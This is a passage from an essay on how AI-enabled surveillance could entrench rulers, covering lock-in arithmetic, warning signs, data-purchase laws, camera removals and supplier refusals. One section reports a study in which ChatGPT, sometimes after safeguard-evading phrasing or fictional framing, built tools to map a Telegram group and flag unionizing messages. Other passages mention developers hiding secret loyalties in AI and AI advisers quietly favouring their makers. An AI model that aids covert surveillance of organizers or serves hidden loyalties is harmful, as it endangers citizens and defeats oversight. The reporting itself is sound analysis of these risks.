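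Succession is harder to control, because rulers die. Clare notes that Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, put public money into longevity research and took blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. AI might offer another way to keep control. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can, to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The dominant power would train the AI to understand and uphold the constitution, put it in charge of automated police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. It would also periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose.

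The ruler would have to trust the AI, just as the plotters of an AI-enabled coup would. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article suggests that fear of the AI turning on them may hold some people back.

If freer countries survive, they can shelter exiles, broadcast news and show a regime's own elite that another way of life works better. They may not be able to force change, especially in a country with nuclear weapons. These influences would disappear under a world government, or if every state were equally repressive.

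Closing most of these routes would not make the monitoring permanent. Suppose each of the four has an independent 1% chance of ending the monitoring in any given year. The monitoring would then last about 25 years on average. If the ruler closed three routes, it would last 100 years on average, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about 1 in 23,000. Any constant risk eventually ends a regime, so a permanent regime would have to keep reducing that risk.

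MacAskill thinks this could happen, and calls it "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are very likely to stay in power for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. For example, if their chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If it stayed at 10% in every period, they would have only a 35% chance of staying in power for ten periods, or about 10,000 years. Permanent rule therefore depends on whether each period makes the next one safer. Stalin's purges made his own rule safer, but they did not secure his system against his successors.

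### Signs to watch

Nobody can measure monitoring pressure directly, but researchers could track some quantities that are closely related to it. The most direct is the time police take to detect a group compared with the time a group needs to form. In terms of these two times, the earlier survival formula gives the share of groups that finish preparing as:

*share* = 0.5^(*F* / *D*)

Here *F* is the number of weeks a group needs, and *D* is the number of weeks the police take to find half of all groups. If the bus drivers need 26 weeks and *D* is 52, about 71% of such groups succeed in preparing a strike. That share falls to 50% if *D* is 26 weeks and to about 3% if *D* is five weeks. Court records and interviews with exiles could help estimate *D*, though arrest records omit the groups the police never found, which makes the police look faster than they are.

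Another sign is the share of people's contacts that the state can see. Ten drivers who all know one another form 45 pairs. If the state sees 1% of pairs, chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that it sees none of theirs. If it sees 5%, the chance falls to 10%. Researchers could estimate the share from how many people pay in cash, travel past cameras or use messaging services that keep metadata. The figure would overstate the danger for people with an innocent reason to meet, such as drivers at the same depot, and understate it for strangers.

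Whether the loss can be undone depends most on how many people must cooperate in repression, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders and loyal machines would not. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, therefore recommends keeping people essential to the institutions that matter most. Delhi's mass detentions took tens of thousands of security personnel, while Henan's red health codes took far fewer. If most of a country's repression worked like the health codes, few people could obstruct it by refusing to cooperate.

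Another sign is how recently the state gave up a monitoring power because someone outside the ruling group demanded it. A government that does this from time to time has not passed the threshold, however extensive its surveillance. One that has never done it may only have faced weak demands, so this sign is more useful for showing that a country has not crossed the threshold than for proving that it has.

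### Why nobody might notice

People who hide their anger look the same as people who are content, an objection Slee raised to cascade models. If monitoring became effective enough to stop all organizing, the country would look as quiet as a well-governed one. A temporary breakdown in monitoring might show the difference, because people would start to organize only if fear had been stopping them. But a government that suspected this would try hard to prevent such breakdowns.

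Brutality is not a reliable warning either. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that only a small fraction of totalitarian violence was necessary to keep power, and most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who wanted only to stay in office could therefore be much milder. Hadshar adds that leaders who were certain of keeping power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. A government that releases prisoners and tolerates more criticism may be reforming, or it may no longer fear losing power.

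Elections might not reveal the change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America in which voters keep choosing whichever candidate offers the best material benefits. They are getting richer and see little to object to, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, steer investment and shape what people believe. Hadshar also worries that people will come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, which could make it harder to notice that power was becoming concentrated.

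MacAskill goes further, arguing that if most future citizens were AI systems, or if parents could choose their children's preferences, a ruler could fill a country with beings designed to support the regime. Surveillance would then be unnecessary because nobody would ever want to rebel. This scenario is much more speculative than existing police capabilities, but it would meet the definition of an irreversible loss.

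In the model, the early decline can be very slow, which is a more ordinary reason people might miss the threshold. If monitoring pressure rises from 1.5 to 1.6 in a country where half the population is organized, the organized share takes about 32 years to fall to 25%, but only about ten more to fall to 5%. For most of a generation, people would see a gradual decline in union membership and club attendance, which they could easily blame on television or long working hours.

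Waiting also makes recovery more expensive. The table shows how far monitoring pressure has to fall to stop the decline, depending on how many people are still organized when somebody acts:

| Share still organized | Monitoring pressure must fall below |
|---|---|
| 37.5% or more | 1.56 |
| 25% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.26 |
| 5% | 1.14 |
| Almost nobody | 1.00 |

Early on, a small cut would be enough, but few people would see the need for it. By the time the need was obvious, a much larger cut would be necessary, and few organizations would be left to demand it. MacAskill similarly argues that the point of no return could come well before anyone invents the technology to rule forever, because rulers can use a short period of secure power to prepare for a longer one.

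### Reasons to doubt that any loss would be permanent

Monitoring the public would not stop plots by regime insiders, who removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count, although monitoring the insiders might. But a general who seizes power may keep the surveillance in place, and citizens would still be unable to organize. Splits within the elite are therefore better evidence that any ruler can be overthrown than that citizens will regain the ability to coordinate privately.

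Foreign armies overthrew the surveillance states of Nazi Germany and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, and neither government could have saved itself by watching its citizens more closely. While rival powers exist, the possibility of such a defeat remains a strong objection to any forecast that a surveillance state will be permanent. The objection is weaker for states with nuclear weapons, and it would disappear if one state came to dominate the world.

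Economic failure is a less dependable remedy. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan observes that communist governments gave people poor incentives to produce consumer goods but solid or excellent ones in the sectors they cared about, including the secret police and border guards. A poor country can therefore still be well policed. Poverty threatens a ruler when it leaves soldiers unpaid or lets rivals pull ahead militarily, and AI that did most of the labor could make both less likely.

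The people who run the monitoring can also turn against the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. An AI system would give its operators similar opportunities, and Hadshar warns that a developer could build in secret loyalties that the government might never detect. But whoever captures a monitoring system has a reason to keep it. General Chun Doo-hwan, who headed the army's security command, led the investigation into Park's murder and within a year was president. South Koreans forced a return to free presidential elections in 1987 through mass protests, which workers and students were still able to organize.

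Finally, people who predicted permanent rule have been wrong before. In January 1989 Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall could still be standing in 50 or 100 years, and it opened that November. Newer methods of control have also disappointed their users. In China, people became less compliant with everyday rules once they got used to new surveillance. These cases are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a particular system cannot fall.

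MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence about a future in which its causes have disappeared. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost control because they died, made mistakes, faced rivals or met inventions they had not foreseen, and he thinks advanced AI could remove each of these causes. His reply shows that permanent control is possible in principle, but only if all of these causes disappear. Ending private coordination would remove only one of the threats to a ruler, and a government could do that long before it had removed the others.

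## What can still limit or reverse surveillance

In the model of collapse and regrowth, a small early cut in monitoring can save the groups that still exist, while a late cut has to be much larger. Encryption provides part of that cut by hiding what people write. The other limits act on different steps of monitoring, and in each case somebody is in a position to undo them:

| Limit | Steps it interrupts | Who can undo it |
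|---|---|---|
| Rules on buying, merging and keeping data | Collecting data, linking records | Legislators, or agencies that use an exemption |
| Limits on facial recognition | Identifying people | Legislators, or police who ask another force to run the search |
| Removing cameras | Collecting data | The next city council, or neighbours who keep their cameras |
| Refusal by suppliers and staff | Reading, predicting, acting | A rival supplier, or a court that orders compliance |
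| Technical safeguards | Collecting data, identifying people | Whoever runs the system or outlaws the tools |
| Openness about what officials do | Acting on the results | Officials who classify or falsify the records |

### Buying, merging and keeping data

Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, American police have needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over months of a customer's location records, but they can buy similar records without one. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, companies that sell personal information. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI still buys this data. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can do the same.

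A warrant requirement matters most before a group has attracted attention. A judge will ask why the police suspect a particular person, and police looking for an unannounced strike can't answer. With purchased data, they can start with the phones at a bus depot and find suspects by listing those that are at the same flat every Tuesday evening.

The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A newer bipartisan bill, the SAFE Act, would end them, according to The Washington Times (2026). It would also require officials to get a court order before reading Americans' messages that turn up in foreign intelligence data.

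Agencies collected those messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Existing court orders stay in force until they expire, which Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) says will happen on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally have to show a court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

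An expiry date on a surveillance law forces its supporters to organize a majority to keep it, where opponents would otherwise need a majority to repeal it. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed on a 212 to 212 tie, according to the watchdog group POGO, so the old rules continued. A tie over renewal would end those rules. But senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to do it through the annual defence bill. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

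The FBI argues that waiting for warrants would delay its response to urgent threats too much, and the SAFE Act makes an exception for emergencies. AI makes the dispute more important. The privacy group EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI on both purchased data and Section 702 data.

Some rules restrict the trade in personal data. Techdirt reports that the Supreme Court voted eight to one in June to back fines on AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to customers' locations. In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A state can't forbid the FBI to buy data, but it can reduce how much is for sale. Since August 2026, California has required data brokers to delete the records of residents who ask through a single state website. In February, *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United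 States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) described a privacy bill that had passed the Massachusetts Senate and would keep personal data from federal agencies by restricting what companies can do with it.

California's rule partly addresses Alston and Carugati's complaint that legal corrections leave old data in place. It helps only people who ask, and it can't recall copies an agency has already bought.

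Limits on merging data stop a government from turning a harmless record into a dangerous one. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies can share with one another, but it allows any "routine use" that an agency has announced, and a presidential order in March 2025 told agencies to share more. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares AI systems in six countries, shows how merged data can be used against protesters. Moscow's Sfera system lets metro passengers pay with their faces. Officials presented it as a modern convenience and connected it to passport and other government databases. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and they arrested some past protesters ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data would not have prevented this, because it exempts the police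 and security services.

Limits on how long the police can keep data also restrict how far back they can search. Suppose the bus drivers meet once a week for 26 weeks, and one of them comes under suspicion in the last week. The police can reconstruct the last four meetings if they keep location records for 30 days, and all 26 if they keep them for a year. New Hampshire requires police to delete licence-plate scans within three minutes unless a scan matches a list of wanted vehicles, which leaves almost nothing to search later.

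### Facial recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using real-time facial recognition in public, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve these exceptions. The Act does not apply to national security, and it has looser rules for searching recorded footage. Those looser rules are a serious gap for organizers, because police can arrest the first people to protest the next morning as easily as on the day.

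The United States has no comparable federal law. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. But in 2024 the Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Virginia restricted the technology in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later.

Thirteen police forces in Britain use vans that scan the faces of passers-by, and Sania and colleagues found only a patchwork of recommendations on their use. Independent auditors had noted that the officers running the vans could largely decide for themselves whether a deployment was proportionate.

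A ban on recognizing faces leaves the cameras in place, so a later government could reverse it with a new law and a software update. If the cameras had been taken down, that government would need more time and money to resume surveillance because it would have to install them again.

### Do installed cameras ever come down?

Licence-plate readers are a good test of whether they do. These cameras record when and where each vehicle passes, so they can show who parked near a union hall. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, says it has more than 120,000 of them in over 6,000 communities, recording about 20 billion scans a month. The company gave these figures to the Washington Post, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian campaign group, cites them.

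Cancellations of Flock camera contracts rose quickly in 2026. In February, Michigan Public (2026) counted at least 30 localities that had switched off their Flock cameras or ended contracts since the start of 2025. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 cancellations by cities and counties from 2021 to the end of August 2026, including 90 that August. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, keeps a separate list that begins in 2025 and covers all suppliers. The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports that this list had passed 100 by September.

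Some of these were complete removals. Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its readers and decided not to hire another company, according to Centers (2026) in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. Monroe County, Indiana, ended its contract more than a year early and set aside $3,000 to take down six cameras. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that Texas and Florida restricted Flock's use statewide around the same time.

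Still, 214 is equal to only about 3.6% of the communities Flock serves. Even at August's pace, it would take more than five years for all of them to leave if no new ones joined. The count also overstates how much surveillance has ended, because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and dates each entry by the vote or announcement instead of the day the cameras were turned off. Diaz (2026) found in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that some cities have only changed supplier. Denver replaced Flock with Axon.

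A city that removes its cameras may not protect its residents much, because neighbouring towns, businesses and homeowners' associations keep theirs. A driver who used to pass ten cameras on the way to a meeting and now passes three still leaves a record. Sania and colleagues argue that this divided ownership makes the network hard to dismantle, since no single authority can switch it off. Of the six systems they studied, mostly in mid-2025, city officials had formally dismantled only one, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud that had done badly in bias audits.

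People turned against the plate readers partly because of visible failures. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* describes a former California officer accused of using Flock to follow his mistress, and an audit of Los Angeles's cameras over two months. The audit found 337 correct alerts and 161 in which the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, so about a third were false. A system that made fewer mistakes, and that police used only against organizers, might provoke much less opposition.

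Officials gave up a monitoring power because outsiders demanded it, so the cancellations meet one test for whether a loss is still reversible. Residents could make that demand because they could meet, speak at council hearings and vote without fear. The cancellations are therefore weak evidence about whether people could remove cameras in a country where attending such a meeting was dangerous.

### When suppliers and staff refuse

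Soldiers who refuse to shoot can bring down a ruler because he needs thousands of them. Fewer people supply and run surveillance systems, and a government can often replace them. Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing drone footage. Google then let its contract end in 2019, but the program continued with other companies.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. The Guardian, whose reporting had prompted the decision, said the unit had moved the data out within days. The cutoff caused the unit some delay and trouble but didn't destroy the recordings.

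Some suppliers can't lawfully refuse to assist surveillance. The Congressional Research Service notes that if a phone or internet company ignores a Section 702 directive, the surveillance court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt. Staff who are supposed to check a system's results might not resist either. Israeli analysts using Lavender, a program that picked out suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

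In 2026, the US Defense Department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, and that the law rather than a contractor should set the limits.

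On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the defence department. After criticism, OpenAI added wording to the agreement against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic as probable retaliation for its public stance. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation.

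Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the issue of purchased data and probably helped bring about the limits in OpenAI's contract, but the government could still get AI because another supplier was ready. A contract limits a customer only while someone can check what the customer does with the model, which is difficult on classified networks.

### What the models themselves refuse

AI companies also restrict how their ordinary customers can use AI for surveillance. OpenAI forbids building facial recognition databases without consent and predicting crime from a person's traits alone. Anthropic forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent, though it has made exceptions for some government work, such as analysing foreign intelligence.

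Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It lists freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Legitimacy depends on whether people gained the power through a fair process, whether it stays subject to checks that can later undo it, and whether they use it openly. The reasoning resembles the argument that an AI that replaces soldiers should be able to refuse as they could. The absolute ban covers only the most extreme power grabs, and specialized models may follow different rules.

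Written rules do not guarantee that an AI system will refuse surveillance requests. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, put 110 surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were plain and half used tricks such as fictional settings or claims of authority. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain repeated the other 22 with a standard phrase designed to get around safeguards, eight more succeeded. Of the 55 requests that used tricks, 40 succeeded.

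Several answers would help someone trying to stop a strike. One plain request produced a program that recorded a Telegram group's messages, mapped its members' connections and ranked the ten most influential accounts. A request framed as science fiction produced a network monitor that flagged messages about unionizing and alerted management. In another case, ChatGPT declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how a government could combine cameras, phone metadata and social media to identify organizers.

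The study shows that a supplier's safeguards can fail on direct requests from users with no special skill, but its figures are not a general rate of compliance. Hussain developed the requests partly by trying what worked, ran each main request only once, and included tasks with innocent uses, such as placing street cameras. OpenAI's public site also did not show which version of the model produced the answers.

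A company that runs its own model can at least notice misuse and close an account. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and its developer never sees what they ask it to do.

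A government needs only one willing supplier. If each of ten suppliers independently had a 90% chance of refusing, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one agreed. A government can also use open-weight models without any supplier's agreement. The best of these trail the leading commercial models by months, so they are probably at least as capable as the models that Lermen and colleagues used to identify anonymous accounts. Repression may not even require advanced AI. Sania and colleagues report that the police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, used simple rules to choose people for detention.

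AI companies that refuse to help can still make surveillance harder for a government that lacks the computing power or engineers to run a large system itself. Their refusal may also matter in a sudden seizure of power, when the plotters have no time to replace a model that does not follow their orders.

### Technical safeguards

Barez and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, proposed in May 2025 that AI researchers work on three kinds of protection: ways to use data without exposing individuals, explanations of automated decisions that courts can check, and tools that let citizens evade surveillance.

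The first relies heavily on differential privacy, which adds random errors so that a result reveals little about any one person. In a simple version, each phone reports whether its owner was at a certain place, but tells the truth only 75% of the time. The protection comes from a limit on how much more likely a report can be if she was there than if she wasn't:

*P*(report | there) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(report | not there)

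Here *ε* measures the privacy lost, so a smaller value means more protection. A "yes" is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times as likely from someone who was there as from someone who was not, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 1,000 of ten million people attended a secret meeting, a "yes" would raise the chance that a given person was there only from 0.01% to 0.03%. A transport planner could still use such reports to estimate that a million people had taken the bus, usually to within about 5,500.

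Repeated reports weaken this protection. Ten weekly "yes" reports in a row would raise that 0.01% to about 86%, if the same people met each time and the random errors were independent. A system therefore needs a limit on how often anyone can request reports, and public logs to verify that the limit is kept. The police also have no reason to add errors to data they collect themselves, so differential privacy works best when phones add the errors before sending any data.

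Explanations would help people whom a system flags by mistake or because of their religion or ethnicity, but they would do less for an organizer it identified correctly. If the police can truthfully explain that they flagged a driver because she was recruiting strikers, her protection has to come from a law that allows her to recruit them.

Tools for evading surveillance, such as software that disguises faces in photos or hides patterns in internet traffic, need no cooperation from the state. Barez and colleagues argue that an arms race is not futile, citing PGP, an early encryption program, and Tor, which hides what its users visit online. Both were cheap and shifted some power to citizens. Barez and colleagues accept that disguises may fail when recognition software improves, and that the people who most need them may find them hardest to use. If few people use a disguise, it can also make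 them stand out, as the masks did at the metro station in Delhi. The proposals are a research agenda, so there is little evidence yet of how much they would protect a group that police were hunting.

### Making the powerful visible

Another approach is to protect ordinary people's privacy while exposing how officials use their power. Citizens could then see what their watchers are doing, which prisoners in a panopticon cannot. If every police search left a public record, everyone would learn at the same moment that officers were looking for strikers.

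In September 2026, American intelligence agencies took a small step toward transparency by publishing their first report on the commercial data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, notes that the report gives some figures on purchases, uses and spending, and argues that Congress should demand the same from federal police. In 2025, the news site 404 Media used search logs to show that local officers were searching Flock's cameras on behalf of immigration authorities. This became one of the main complaints in cities that later cancelled their Flock contracts. But Sania and colleagues found that officers often gave such vague reasons for their searches that the logs were useless for an audit.

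Openness can go too far if it covers officials' private conversations, because the ministers and generals best placed to restrain a ruler also need to talk unobserved. Publishing contracts, purchases, searches and the number of people flagged makes more sense. The people who examine those records need privacy too. Epstein warns that location data makes it easy to track people who peacefully observe immigration agents.

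### Governments that ignore such rules

One objection is that these limits bind the governments that least need them. A warrant rule in Massachusetts does not protect a Uyghur in Xinjiang, and a police state can exempt itself, as Russia did. Limits might even put lawful governments at a disadvantage against foreign spies and terrorists.

For that reason, domestic rules will probably not free people who already live under such governments. Export controls and foreign support may help them a little, but a state with its own engineers and open-weight models can do without most imports.

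The rules also affect what a harsher government would inherit. A new ruler can quickly repeal a privacy law, but can't search records that nobody kept or use cameras that nobody installed. If building the system took three years, the bus drivers could complete six 26-week preparations in a row. They would have far less time if the previous government had left behind a national network of cameras, merged databases and software to search them. The delay helps only if people notice the change of direction and organize before the new system is ready.
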